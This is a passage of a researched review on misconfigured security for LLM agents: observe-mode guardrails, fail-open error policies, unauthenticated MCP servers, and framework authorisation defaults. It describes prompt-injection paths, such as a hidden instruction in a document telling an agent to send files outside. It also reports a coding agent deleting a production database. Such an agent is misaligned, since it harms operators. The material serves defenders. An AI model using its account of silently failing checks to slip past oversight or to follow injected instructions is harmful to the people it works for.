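# Configuration errors in the security of LLM agents: defaults, defence plugins, iteration limits and logs

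## How an agent's protection depends on its settings

An LLM agent is a large language model that works in a loop, choosing a tool call, reading the result and choosing again until it stops. The tools may run shell commands, search files, query a database or send messages, so an agent's mistake can have effects outside the conversation. The model only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, runs the loop and executes the tool calls. Most of the software that protects an agent's operator is in the harness or runs next to it. This software includes guardrails, which inspect inputs, outputs or tool calls and can block them, and sandboxes, which restrict the files, processes and network addresses an agent can reach. It usually also includes approval steps, limits and logs.

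Guardrails, sandboxes and logs all have settings. By changing one value, an operator can make a guardrail record actions instead of blocking them, widen a sandbox or drop part of a log. The default settings may also give too little protection. In either case, the agent keeps working. A configuration error is a setting, chosen or left at its default, that gives less protection than the operator intends or the deployment needs.

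### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the agent loop in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt containing general instructions, tool definitions, a description of the sandbox and of when to ask for approval, the working directory and, last, the user's request. It sends the prompt to the model, which replies with either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, e.g. to list the files in a directory. If the model requests a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until a reply contains no tool call, and control then returns to the user.

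A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before the final message, according to Bolin. Every tool result goes into the same prompt as the operator's instructions, so the text of a file or web page becomes part of the input for the model's next reply.

Here, a "turn" is one pass round the loop, meaning one model reply and the tool calls it requests, and a "run" is the whole series of turns. Bolin instead uses "turn" for the whole exchange from a user's message to the final answer.

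### Where the protections attach

Each protection acts at a particular place in the loop.

| Protection | Place in the loop | What its settings decide |
|---|---|---|
| Input check | Before text enters the prompt | Whether it inspects only the user's request or tool results too; whether it blocks |
| Tool-call check | Between the model's reply and the execution of the call | Which tools and arguments the policy refuses; what happens if the check cannot finish |
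| Approval step | Also before execution, with a person deciding | Which calls wait for a person |
| Sandbox | Around the tool while it executes | Which files, processes and addresses are within reach |
| Iteration limit | Before each new turn | How many turns a run may take |
| Log | Alongside every step | Which events, and how much of their content, the harness keeps |

It matters where a protection is applied, because it does not cover what happens elsewhere. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides. Users can add other tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common protocol that agents use to reach external tools and data, but the MCP servers that offer those tools have to enforce their own guardrails. An operator who adds such a server to the settings file and assumes that the sandbox covers it has made a configuration error, even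 if the sandbox's own settings are unchanged.

In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026) examined this more systematically. They listed 15 paths by which an agent's action can reach its effect and eight arrangements of controls, from none at all to enforcement in the operating-system kernel. They then ran a fixed set of 15 test actions and compared what each control had recorded with what the kernel had observed. Some of the differences result from configuration. For example, a gateway is a checking proxy between the harness and its tool servers. It checks one of the 15 paths if the operator routes only the HTTP tool servers through it, and three if the operator also routes the local tool servers through it, even if the policy is the same.

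Even with both the harness's own permission checks and a gateway in place, eight of the 15 test actions, including file writes and direct network connections, took effect with no policy evaluation. The other seven were tool calls, and all of them were checked. Enforcement in the kernel can in principle reach more paths, but kernel events give little information about what an action means, because they carry a file path or an address and no tool name. The one kernel control tested missed eight of the 15 actions, including all seven tool calls. The tests exercised only four of the 15 paths in the coverage map, so the rest of the map rests on analysis of the designs.

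Toyoda and colleagues count an action as "checked" if it crossed a control's position. They point out that this does not mean the control decides correctly or that anyone has configured its policy well. A perfectly placed gateway would get a perfect score even if its policy permitted everything.

### Configuration errors, software bugs and prompt injection

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *configuration settings* in its glossary of security terms as all the parameters that someone can change in hardware, software or firmware and that affect a system's security posture or functionality. The glossary gives several definitions of *misconfiguration*, the most specific of which is a setting that violates a configuration policy or permits unintended behaviour affecting security. NIST generally counts both misconfigurations and software flaws as vulnerabilities,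 but for one of its product-validation programmes it uses "vulnerability" only for flaws.

Distinguishing software bugs from configuration errors is useful to a defender because they are fixed differently. A software bug is code that departs from what its developers meant, and the developers have to patch it. In a configuration error, the code does what the setting specifies. The operator can fix the error by changing the value, and the vendor can fix it for everyone by changing the default.

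It can be hard to tell from outside whether a guardrail fails to block an action because of a setting or because of a fault in the code. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 496 places in 40 open-source agents where the program calls a model and acts on the reply. In Skyvern, an agent that operates web browsers, the policy engine denied a test click in every run, but the code that carries out clicks never read the decision. An operator would see much the same from a working guardrail in observe mode, which records violations without blocking them. An operator can fix the observe-mode problem by changing the setting, but Weng and colleagues had to write a patch for Skyvern.

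Khoj, a personal assistant in the same study, has an option for fetching web pages directly, which its developers warned must stay off outside single-user installations. Once an administrator enables it, every user's chat can fetch pages from inside the server's own network. The feature is intentional but unsuitable for a shared server, so the definition of a configuration error has to include what the deployment needs as well as what the operator intends.

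Counting protections does not reveal either fault. Weng and colleagues found checks in code both before and after the model call at 82% of the places they examined, but only 5.3% met every constraint that the task there required. That standard is strict, and a language model drafted the constraints, though human reviewers checked them. Only 17% of the shortfalls were technically exploitable. Still, the gap between 82% and 5.3% is large enough that an auditor learns little from being told that a guardrail is present.

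Prompt injection is a separate problem because it arrives with the data, so even an agent with a flawless harness and flawless settings can receive one. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) uses "indirect prompt injection" for attacks in which someone embeds malicious instructions in external content, such as a document, web page or email, and the application later carries them into the prompt.

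An agent's settings determine how far a prompt injection gets. Suppose an agent summarises documents from suppliers, and one document contains a hidden instruction to send the agent's files to an outside address. The instruction enters the prompt as part of a tool result, and on the next turn the model may request the transfer. No files have been sent yet. If the tool-call check blocks transfers to unknown addresses, the harness returns a refusal to the model and the attack ends there, leaving only a log entry. If the check is misconfigured to only record calls, and the sandbox permits any address, the harness executes the transfer like any other tool call. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang make the same point about privileges, noting that a string that is harmless in a sandboxed chatbot can be dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

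The model itself often declines to produce harmful output. Weng and colleagues tested 60 exploitable weaknesses, some of which needed an attacker and some only a model error, and 22 of them never triggered. In 15 of those 22, the model or a safety mechanism of the service that hosts it had declined to produce the harmful value. A working check in the program prevented very few of the 22. An operator who sees no harm from injections may therefore be seeing only that the model happened to decline, which no setting in the harness guarantees.

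### Why the loss is silent

A guardrail has a visible effect only when it refuses a request, and it rarely refuses ordinary ones. A user who asks for a summary or a database lookup gets the same answer whether the guardrail is on, off or only recording. Switching off a guardrail is therefore close to a pure case of silent failure, a loss of protection that produces no error and no visible change in the agent's behaviour.

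Computer security researchers have known about this problem for half a century. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper, Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to keep protection mechanisms small and simple, because errors that open an unwanted access path go unnoticed in normal use. Users seldom try improper paths, so someone has to inspect the mechanism directly, which is feasible only if it is small. Levchenko (2017) reproduces the passage for computer security students in *CSE 127*.

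When a sandbox is too strict, it breaks a task, the user complains, and somebody loosens it. Users rarely complain about settings that are too lax, so complaints give an operator hardly any evidence of those errors.

An agent can complete its task even after losing a protection, so task success is a poor way to detect the loss. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents built on seven models carry out file, upload and database tasks that included a protective step, such as a backup or a scan, and made services fail during the runs. Of the 496 runs with a fault that ended normally, 50 lost a protection after the fault, and in 39 of those 50 the agent still completed the task the user had asked for. These losses resulted from a fault during the run and the agent's response to it, whereas a configuration error would be present from the start, so the figures do not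 give a rate for misconfigured agents.

Toyoda and colleagues faced the same problem in their own laboratory. A control that had started but was not yet enforcing anything would have spoiled their results without any sign. Their software therefore begins each run by sending one action that the policy must deny, and it starts measuring only after the action is refused and the record of the refusal arrives.

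### Failing open and failing closed

A check may also fail to finish even when it is switched on and correctly placed, for example because the guardrail's server is down or its reply is unreadable or takes too long. The harness then either lets the waiting action proceed (fail-open) or blocks it (fail-closed).

MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes failing open as falling back, on an error, to a state less secure than the available alternatives. According to MITRE, developers usually choose this because they want the system to "fail functional", which keeps down administration and support costs. A company will not want its customer-service agent to stop whenever the guardrail has an outage, and it may reasonably accept an unchecked action for some harmless lookups. But administrators commonly expect a system that fails open to block actions when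 a check fails, and MITRE warns of a false sense of security.

Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has an optional check that asks a model whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. Weng and colleagues traced six ways in which the check can return a verdict. Five of them allow the call, including when the model's reply is empty or unreadable, or when the request fails. Two later guards would have blocked the call on an error, but the error never reaches them because the policy check has already converted it into an ordinary "allow". This behaviour is a bug because it is in the program code. If a product instead has a setting for what happens when a check fails, often under a name like "error policy", the wrong value is a configuration error with the same result.

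The preference for failing closed goes back to the principle of fail-safe defaults, which Saltzer and Schroeder credit to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965. On the page that Levchenko reproduces, they tell designers to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion", so that the protection scheme denies access by default and identifies the conditions under which it is allowed. Their argument is mostly about mistakes, since in a large system somebody will fail to consider some object properly. A mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to refuse legitimate access, which people notice quickly, whereas a mistake in one that lists exclusions tends to allow access it should have refused, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

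The principle determines what happens to an action that no rule mentions, whereas the error policy determines what happens when the check fails, so a harness can get one right and the other wrong. The same reasoning applies to both, because in each case the safe choice makes the mistake visible. Not all agent products follow the principle. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) traces every public incident in its collection to products or modes that allow all actions until the user restricts them.

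### An invented email agent

The settings are easier to compare in a single example. The agent, the retailer that runs it and all the values in the example are invented. The agent works for the retailer's customer-service department, where it reads customer email, queries the customer database and sends replies. A guardrail checks its tool calls.

| Setting | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail mode | Observe | The guardrail records violations and does not block them |
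| Error policy | Allow | If a check cannot complete, the action proceeds |
| Check timeout | 5 seconds | After this time the harness treats the check as unable to complete |
| Iteration limit | 50 turns per run | The harness stops the run after 50 turns |
| Message content in logs | Off | The log omits the text of messages |
| Settings file | Writable by the agent | The agent's own tools can change the file that holds these values |

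In an ordinary run, a customer emails to ask where a parcel is. The harness puts the email into the prompt. The model requests a database lookup on the first turn and a reply to the customer on the second. On the third, it reports that the work is done, and the run ends.

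## Insecure defaults and how many deployments keep them

An operator who installs an agent usually has to supply a few values, such as a model name and an API key. For every other setting, the harness uses the developers' default. A protection that is on by default therefore covers everyone who installs the product, while an optional one covers only the operators who learn that it exists, turn it on and put up with the inconvenience.

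Many operators seem never to revisit the defaults. Marr, in *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, describes an internet scan in which the security company Intruder found many AI services that looked freshly installed and had no authentication, so they did not check who was connecting. The cause was in the projects' source code, which left authentication off by default. A scan cannot show whether an operator missed the setting or saw it and left it off, but the service is equally open either way.

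Operators also copy settings from each other and from vendors' examples. When Intruder's engineers tested some of the applications in a lab, they found passwords written into setup examples and Docker Compose files, which list the containers to start and their settings. Everyone who copies such a file gets the same password. Copying also makes a bad default harder to correct, because a program normally applies its default only where a setting is missing. If a template spells out the old value, a later release with a better default won't change it.

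### Five kinds of default

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* sorts agent products into five classes by what they permit before the user has configured anything, based on public documentation as of April 2026. The table lists four of the classes, with the paper's examples.

| Default | Before any configuration | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Every action proceeds until the user adds restrictions | Aider, a coding agent that has no sandbox |
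| Partial | Common actions proceed, and dangerous ones wait for approval | Claude Code's "ask" mode; Cursor, which edits files automatically but asks before running shell commands |
| Closed | Actions outside a narrow boundary fail until the user permits them | Codex's standard sandbox; Gemini CLI's restricted mode; Copilot CLI, which asks the user to trust each directory |
| Tiered | Different layers of the product have different defaults | OpenClaw, a self-hosted agent platform; Amazon Bedrock, where the operator has to attach a guardrail explicitly |

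The fifth class, "configurable", covers products that leave the choice to whoever deploys them. If the code allows an action when the deployer has supplied no policy, the default is in practice open.

The classes help compare products, but they give little indication of how much riskier an open default is. The paper traces all its public incidents to the open class, but users have to switch on two of its examples of that class, Copilot CLI's "YOLO" mode and Cursor's Auto-Run. It lists the same two products in their ordinary modes as closed and partial. Its main example of an incident is from July 2025, when Replit's coding agent deleted a production database, which the paper traces to a sandbox setting that gave the agent write access to production during a development task. The paper does not count the deployments in each class that ran without an incident, so the classes' incident rates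 cannot be compared.

A product can also have restrictive defaults in one respect and permissive defaults in another. All the examples in the table concern what the agent may do. Separate defaults govern who may give the agent orders, and most of the measurements made in 2026 concern these.

### Missing authentication and public exposure

In May 2026 Microsoft published findings from Defender for Cloud, its service for monitoring customers' cloud systems. Microsoft defines an *exploitable misconfiguration* as one that combines public exposure, such as a web interface that anyone on the internet can reach, with missing or weak authentication and authorisation (the check on what an identified caller may do). This combination gives an attacker a practical way to run code, read sensitive data or tamper with pipelines, often without a complex exploit. The category is narrower than configuration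 errors in general and would exclude, for example, a guardrail in observe mode on a private server.

Microsoft says that, in its data, misconfigurations account for more than half of the exploitations of cloud-native workloads, including AI applications. It does not give the number of cases or explain how it classified them.

The two halves of the definition are easy to confuse. Suppose the retailer from the invented example runs an MCP server without authentication that gives its email agent access to the customer database. As long as the server is reachable only from the retailer's private network, an attacker first has to get into that network. If an employee then gives the server a public address so that a supplier can test something, anyone who finds the address can query the database. The authentication setting has not changed, and the email agent answers customers as before.

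Microsoft's three main product cases differ in this respect. All three involve applications that operators install on their own systems, two of them on Kubernetes, which runs software in containers across a cluster of machines.

| Product | Authentication by default | Public by default | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mage AI | Off | Yes, with the official Kubernetes installation package | On since version 0.9.78, September 2025 |
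| kagent | Off | No | Still off in late August 2026 |
| AutoGen Studio | Off | No | Microsoft reports none |

Mage AI, an open-source platform for building data and AI pipelines, had the worst combination of defaults. Its official Helm chart, a package of installation settings for Kubernetes, put the application on an internet-facing address with no authentication. The web interface let users run shell commands under an account that effectively had administrator rights over the whole cluster. Microsoft observed attackers exploiting installations that had these defaults. An operator could have created such an installation by following the official instructions and changing nothing.

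Microsoft reported the problem to Mage, and authentication is now on by default. Mage's *OSS changelog* (2025) lists the change under version 0.9.78, released on 18 September 2025, before Microsoft's report. According to a vulnerability notice from the security company Aikido (2025), the insecure default affected versions 0.7.90 to 0.9.77. Operators of those versions can upgrade or turn authentication on themselves. Anyone who has written the old value into a settings file should check it after upgrading. Neither Microsoft nor Mage mentions a change to the public address or the powerful account, so operators should check those separately.

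The fix seems to have followed some disagreement over whether an insecure default is a vulnerability. An outside reporter had raised the same problem against version 0.9.75 and complained, in VulDB's *Submit #510690*, that Mage did not acknowledge it as a vulnerability. It later received an entry in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities. Even then, Aikido's notice rated the risk as medium and described exploitation as difficult in practice, whereas Microsoft describes the attacks as low-effort. They may differ partly because the notice covers only the authentication setting, while Microsoft considered it together with a public address and an administrator account, and a rating for one setting can badly understate the risk of several defaults combined.

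kagent is an open-source framework for running agents on Kubernetes. It is not public by default, but it has no authentication. If an operator does make it public, anonymous visitors can ask its agents to deploy malicious workloads with high privileges, and can obtain API keys stored in its model settings. kagent's *Helm chart configuration reference* still gave the default authentication mode as "unsecure" in late August 2026, with the optional sign-in proxy off and the controller reachable only from inside the cluster. The same file switches on ten ready-made agents, including one that helps with cluster operations. It is quite strict in other places. By default the containers may not run as the root user, for instance, and the file system of the tool server is read-only. These settings restrict what the software can do on its own machine, and they do nothing about who can instruct the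 agents.

AutoGen Studio, Microsoft's low-code tool for building multi-agent workflows, too ships without authentication but is not public by default. On instances that operators had made public, an outsider could tamper with components, deploy malicious agent configurations or extract the API keys of linked AI services. Microsoft's example has these keys in plain text.

A private address does protect kagent and AutoGen Studio, but only as long as nobody changes the network, and it does not stop other software on the same network from reaching them. Operators of either product should turn on authentication before publishing the service, even for a short test.

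### How many servers are open

Microsoft also rates 15% of remote MCP servers as "severely insecure" because callers can reach confidential company data and operate internal systems without signing in. In the cases it observed, outsiders could interact directly with ticketing systems, HR systems and private code repositories. The servers ran each tool with their own privileges instead of those of the user or agent making the request, so an anonymous caller had the same access as the server.

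Microsoft notes that MCP supports authorisation, including the widely used OAuth standard, but does not enforce it. The protocol's history helps explain this. MCP began as a way to connect tools on the user's own machine, so its first specification, of November 2024, did not require authentication for remote servers. A revision in March 2025 made OAuth the framework for authorisation over HTTP. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides this history and the largest of these counts. The researchers collected 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines that index internet-connected systems, sent each one an MCP handshake, and identified 7,973 live servers. Of these, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools with no authentication, 2,312 used a fixed token or API key, and 2,428 used OAuth.

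The 40.55% is well over twice Microsoft's 15%, but the two figures measure different things. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the unauthenticated servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. An operator may have left a demonstration server open on purpose, in which case it is not a configuration error. Microsoft counts only servers that give access to something sensitive. One server in the sample would have qualified: its owner had meant it to be internal, and it held more than 5,000 customer records, including names, phone numbers and addresses. A stricter count could plausibly bring the 40.55% down towards Microsoft's figure, but nobody can check this because Microsoft doesn't publish the number of servers or its test for "severely insecure".

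*Exposed by Design* (2026) found that 380 of 414 internet-facing MCP servers, or 91.8%, lacked OAuth. This third figure is higher than the others mostly because it includes servers that ask for an API key, so it is not the share of servers open to everyone. About 70% of the servers found by Zhou and colleagues would fail the same test. Fixed tokens may also offer little protection. Among the servers reported to maintainers in the *Exposed by Design* study, the token was often predictable or empty, which makes it about as useful as no token. An auditor who checks only that a token setting exists would pass those servers. Across a pool of 640 servers, the study also counted 687 tools for running shell commands that required no authentication.

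Using OAuth does not guarantee secure authentication either. Zhou and colleagues found at least one authentication flaw in each of the 119 OAuth servers they could test fully. However, many of those flaws are in the code, so a different default would not fix them.

Intruder's scan covers a wider range of AI software. Intruder, the security vendor that ran the scan, sells a service that looks for such exposures. The Hacker News carried a version of the study in May 2026 as a contributed piece from a partner, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence. Intruder searched the public logs of web certificates for names that suggest AI, such as those beginning with "ai." or "llm.", and found about two million hosts with about one million exposed services. It scanned those one million services and reported far fewer as open.

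| Software | Found on the internet | Without authentication | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama (runs models on the operator's own hardware) | 5,200+ | 1,652 | about 32% |
| Langflow (builds agent workflows) | 300+ | 25 | about 8% |
| Flowise (builds agent workflows) | 2,650+ | 92 | about 3% |
| Open WebUI (chat interface) | 12,000+ | 24 | about 0.2% |

The shares, calculated from Intruder's rounded totals, vary so much that careless operators can hardly be the whole explanation. Different defaults could produce this variation, but Marr does not list each product's default, and people who install Ollama may differ from those who install a chat interface. Marr also sees the share of open Ollama servers rising, because a Cisco study had put it at 18% in September 2025. This is weak evidence, since the two companies may have sampled differently.

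Even when only a small share of installations are open, some can be serious cases. One open Flowise installation exposed a chatbot service's entire business logic and a list of its stored credentials. Flowise hid the credential values from visitors, but an attacker could still have used the tools connected to them.

The internet scans find only publicly reachable services, so they cannot measure the share of all deployments that lack authentication. They miss agent platforms that run without authentication on a private network, as a default installation of kagent does.

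### Settings in public OpenClaw files

Researchers need configuration files to study settings that are invisible from the internet, such as sandboxes. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected published configuration files for OpenClaw, an open-source platform whose agents run on the operator's own machine and connect to messaging services. On 27 April 2026 they found 104 files in 88 GitHub repositories: 49 templates, 36 backups of configurations that users had run, 14 active deployments and five files in other formats. They had 82 files after removing duplicates and those they could not parse.

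They checked each file for three controls. Execution restrictions limit which shell commands the agent may run, and the sandbox confines its tools to a container. OpenClaw's "gateway authentication" controls who can call the agent. (The gateway here is the agent's entry point, as opposed to a checking proxy in front of tool servers.)

| Files | Number | Execution restricted | Sandbox on | Gateway authentication on |
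|---|---|---|---|---|
| User backups | 36 | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Active deployments | 14 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Community Docker templates | 7 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| All parsed files | 82 | 3 | 0 | 51 |

No file enabled the sandbox, and the three that restricted execution were all templates. Gateway authentication was on in 62% of the files and 81% of the backups. Zhang and colleagues conclude that many operators attend to security but protect the wrong boundary. An authenticated gateway keeps strangers from calling the agent, but it doesn't block hostile instructions in a web page or message that the agent reads during a legitimate session. Protection against those instructions has to come from the sandbox and the execution rules.

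That reading may credit operators with a choice they did not make. A configuration file records a value but not who chose it, so the survey does not show whether those 29 users turned authentication on themselves or kept a value written by an installer or template. If they kept an existing value, the same table would be evidence of how strongly defaults persist, in this case to the operators' benefit. Neither explanation fits the active deployments very well, since only two of the 14 had gateway authentication.

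Templates pass on defaults partly by omitting settings. Zhang and colleagues also downloaded 393 files from the two largest community collections of OpenClaw personalities, which are plain-text instructions that tell the model how to behave. Neither collection contains a settings file, so someone who starts from one of these personalities keeps OpenClaw's defaults. Of the 393 files, 177 contain some security language, such as an instruction never to log API keys. These instructions are only requests to the model, and the harness does not enforce them.

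OpenClaw's defaults are less clear. Zhang and colleagues, who worked with a release from March 2026, write that the default configuration executes tool calls on the model's decision alone and that sandboxing is optional. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* classes OpenClaw as tiered, with the agent layer denying actions by default and the tools inside the sandbox allowed. That classification comes from documentation, which can differ from the product when the product changes quickly. An operator would do better to test an installed copy than to rely on either description.

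Protections may also be off because they are inconvenient. Zhang and colleagues found 14 public bug reports about OpenClaw's system for approving commands. One operator reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals and then loosened the setting. Another report describes a software bug that made one release ignore a security setting altogether.

Public files are not a random sample of deployments. People who publish their configuration may be more experienced than average, or more careless, and companies are unlikely to publish their production settings. OpenClaw's own telemetry recorded more than 40,000 active instances that April, while the survey included 14 active deployments. Zhang and colleagues calculate that 0 of 36 backups is compatible with a true rate of up to 9.7%, and the same calculation for 0 of 14 gives about 23%. Those limits assume random sampling, so the real uncertainty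 is larger. The survey also covers only settings files, which do not show whether an operator has a kind of sandbox from running the whole of OpenClaw inside a container or a virtual machine. Some OpenClaw users may therefore have a sandbox, but on this evidence it is hard to believe that most of them do.

### Default authorisation in agent frameworks

Aider and OpenClaw are finished products, but many companies build their own agents with a framework, a library that supplies the loop and the tool handling. The framework's defaults then carry over into everything they build with it. In *Delegation Without Trust*, a paper dated 31 August, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) examined how four widely used frameworks and protocols handle authorisation by default. Both work for VotalAI, which sells a product that adds authorisation checks.

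They assume that an attacker fully controls the model's output, e.g. through prompt injection, and ask whether anything outside the model still confines the agent. They consider four threats:

- injected text makes the agent misuse authority that it legitimately holds;
- an attacker steals a credential and uses it elsewhere;
- the agent acquires permissions beyond its task;
- an attacker takes over a sub-agent that holds more authority than its part of the work needs.

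They also list eight requirements for a well-governed system. For example, credentials should be short-lived, authority should only narrow when one agent delegates to another, and something other than the model should make authorisation decisions.

LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen (the framework beneath AutoGen Studio) stopped none of the four threats by default and met none of the eight requirements. The fourth entry, the July 2026 revision of MCP's authorisation specification, offered only partial protection against stolen credentials and none by default against the other three threats. It ties each token to one server, so a stolen token does not work on others, and the OAuth model behind it provides short-lived tokens.

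The evidence behind these four results is uneven. Dantuluri and Sundi ran only LangGraph (version 1.2.10). They replaced the model with a script that requested tool calls outside the agent's permitted scope, and checked whether the framework executed them. This is a sensible way to test the framework on its own, but it doesn't show how often a real model would request such calls. For CrewAI and AutoGen they inspected the code that executes tools, and for MCP they read the specification. Their scoring of MCP is also inconsistent. One table credits it with partial key rotation and revocation but no audit trail, while another credits it with a partial audit trail but no key rotation or revocation.

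They also tested a runtime they had built, meant to represent common practice, in which every sub-agent receives the same broad credential and only the model determines what is permitted. It failed against all four threats, but this result adds little because the runtime had none of the eight protections.

The central finding about LangGraph is better supported, because Dantuluri and Sundi cite an independent audit that reached it too. Mellafe Zuvic audited LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, and found that none of them by default checks each call and its arguments against a policy before executing it and blocks calls that fail.

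Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that none of the frameworks claims to be an authorisation system. A developer can add the missing check, and leaving it out is a configuration error only if the deployment needs one, as most agents with access to customer data would. If the retailer had built its email agent on LangGraph and added nothing, the customer-database tool would run any lookup the model generated, including one requested in a customer's email.

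## Defence plugins that are installed but do not block

Developers can add the authorisation check that LangGraph and similar frameworks leave out, often by installing a ready-made guardrail. The guardrail's effect depends on four settings: whether it is running, whether it blocks what it detects, which parts of the agent it covers, and what happens when a check cannot finish. A mistake in any one of them can let a harmful action through.

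Four products show which defaults vendors usually choose. DefenseClaw is Cisco's guardrail software for OpenClaw and for coding agents such as Claude Code. Grafana's *Set up guards* describes checks, called guards, that an application can request from Grafana's monitoring service before each model call. Algolia, a search company, offers guardrails for the customer-facing agents its clients build. OpenAI publishes a Guardrails library that replaces its ordinary API client with one that runs checks on every request. OpenAI's *Quickstart* gives the library's defaults.

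| Product | On by default | On a violation | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| DefenseClaw | No | Records it (observe mode) | The action proceeds |
| Grafana guards | No | Denies or warns, as chosen for each guard | The request proceeds, after at most 5 seconds |
| Algolia guardrails | No | Replaces the message with a fixed response | The message passes |
| OpenAI Guardrails library | Yes, once a developer uses its client | Stops the request | The request proceeds |

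All four fail open by default.

### Whether the guardrail is running

Setting up DefenseClaw takes two commands. The first installs its scanners and a supporting service but leaves the guardrail off, which Cisco's *FAQ* describes as deliberately conservative. An operator who runs only the first command has DefenseClaw running but no guardrail in front of the model.

The second command turns on only part of the guardrail. DefenseClaw can check text with fixed rules, mostly text patterns, and with an LLM judge, a second model that classifies the text. The judge is off by default to keep costs predictable, according to Cisco's *Defaults*. Even when the operator enables the judge, DefenseClaw starts it only after finding a model and an API key for it.

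The setting names can be misleading. Operators choose a permissive, default or strict rule pack. The strict pack contains stricter prompts for the judge but does not start it, so an operator who selects "strict" and changes nothing else gets tighter patterns and a set of prompts that no model receives. A separate policy with the same three names governs the installation of MCP servers and other add-ons, and setting one to strict does not change the other.

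An administrator writes a Grafana guard in Grafana's web interface, but a developer must also enable guard calls in the application's own configuration, where they are off by default. If the developer has not done this, the interface lists a guard that no application calls. An administrator can also restrict a guard to agents with a particular name, and if a developer later renames the agent, the guard no longer matches it. Grafana publishes the rate of guard requests, and a rate of zero for a busy agent shows that the application is not calling the guard. A rate of zero denials does not show this, because a working guard also denies nothing when traffic is harmless.

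### Observe mode

Guardrails make mistakes, and operators tend to switch off one that blocks legitimate work on its first day. Observe mode lets them see what the guardrail would have blocked and adjust its rules before it affects anyone. When Cisco launched DefenseClaw, it suggested starting in a mode that logs everything and blocks nothing, then switching to "action" mode. The FAQ recommends 24 to 72 hours of observation, and a Cisco tutorial recommends a week for every newly connected agent.

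This advice is sensible, but an operator has to remember to follow the second half of it. DefenseClaw's configuration reference lists no setting that ends observe mode after a given time. Until an operator changes the value, DefenseClaw logs even findings that it rates as critical and lets the traffic continue, according to Cisco's *Actions matrix*. The retailer's hypothetical email agent is in this state. Its log may fill with violations, which an operator could mistake for evidence that the guardrail is working.

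Cisco's documentation is inconsistent about which mode a new installation starts in. The configuration reference and the FAQ list observe mode as the default, but the documented setup command writes "action" into the settings file. Both can be true, because a built-in default applies only when the file contains no value. The guardrail would then block for an operator who runs the setup command, but only observe for an operator who edits the file by hand and changes just the on/off setting.

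Action mode does not block everything either. According to *Actions matrix*, it blocks findings rated high or critical and lets medium ones through with a warning. But the default policy in *Defaults* blocks only critical findings and raises an alert for high ones. An operator would have to test what happens to a finding rated high.

A copied example configuration can also fail silently. Cisco's *Tuning* states that the guardrail's configuration has no "action_threshold" setting and no nested "strategy" block, but one of Cisco's own example configurations uses both to make a production system stricter than a development one. If DefenseClaw ignores settings that it does not recognise, as many programs do, an operator who copies the example gets the ordinary thresholds in production and no error message. DefenseClaw's hooks, the points where it attaches to an agent, read "hook_fail_mode" and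 not the old "fail_mode" setting for individual agents, so an operator who sets the old one to "closed" changes nothing.

Other products have an observe mode under a different name. In Grafana, it is a guard whose action is "warn". In OpenAI's library, a violation normally raises an exception that stops the request, but a developer can add "suppress_tripwire=True" to a call and receive the violation as a result instead, as OpenAI's *Tripwires* explains. This option is set in the program's code, but the guardrails are usually listed in a separate configuration file. A reviewer who reads only that file sees a complete set of guardrails and cannot tell that violations don't stop the request.

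The software-security company Mend publishes a library with an interface very similar to OpenAI's but the opposite default. According to Mend's *Enforcement*, the library returns violations as results and lets the request continue unless the developer sets "suppress_enforcement=False". A developer who moves an application from OpenAI's library to Mend's and keeps the default in both replaces a guardrail that blocks violations with one that only reports them. Under Mend's default, the guardrail has no effect on the agent unless the application contains code that reads the results and acts on them.

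### Guardrails that only instruct the model

Some guardrails are only sentences in the prompt, so they have no mode to set. *CoSec* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests how much one such instruction achieves. Its benchmark places an agent in several communities at once, such as a health support group and a workplace chat, and the agent holds information from one that it may not share with another. In each of 208 scenarios, someone tries to obtain protected information through direct requests, planted documents, false memories or a series of innocent-looking steps. A trial counts as a violation if the agent's output discloses protected content.

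Chen and colleagues ran DeepSeek 4.1 Flash in two harnesses, OpenClaw and Hermes, and gave the agent the same instruction on the first turn in both. The instruction told the agent to respect community boundaries, distrust unauthorised transfers and avoid disclosing protected content while still completing legitimate tasks.

| Harness | Violations without the instruction | Violations with it | Legitimate tasks completed, without and with |
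|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 82.69% | 58.65% | 91.35%, 94.71% |
| Hermes | 96.15% | 96.15% | 98.56%, 100% |

On OpenClaw, the instruction could stop the agent from writing protected content to a shared file, but the agent sometimes repeated protected details while refusing. On Hermes, early refusals could weaken when the requester asked again. The instruction did not reduce how many legitimate tasks the agent completed on either harness, so there is little reason to leave it out. But more than half of the OpenClaw scenarios still ended in a disclosure, so an operator who treats the instruction as an access control has much less protection than they think.

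On each harness, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash had the highest violation rate of the models Chen and colleagues tested, so a different model might respond better. The choice of model does not so easily explain why the results differed between harnesses, since the model and the instruction were the same. Weng and colleagues had similarly mixed results with three repairs that only labelled untrusted text in the prompt. One label removed the harmful effect, another changed nothing, and in the third case the model had not misbehaved even without a label.

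### Which agents and tools a check covers

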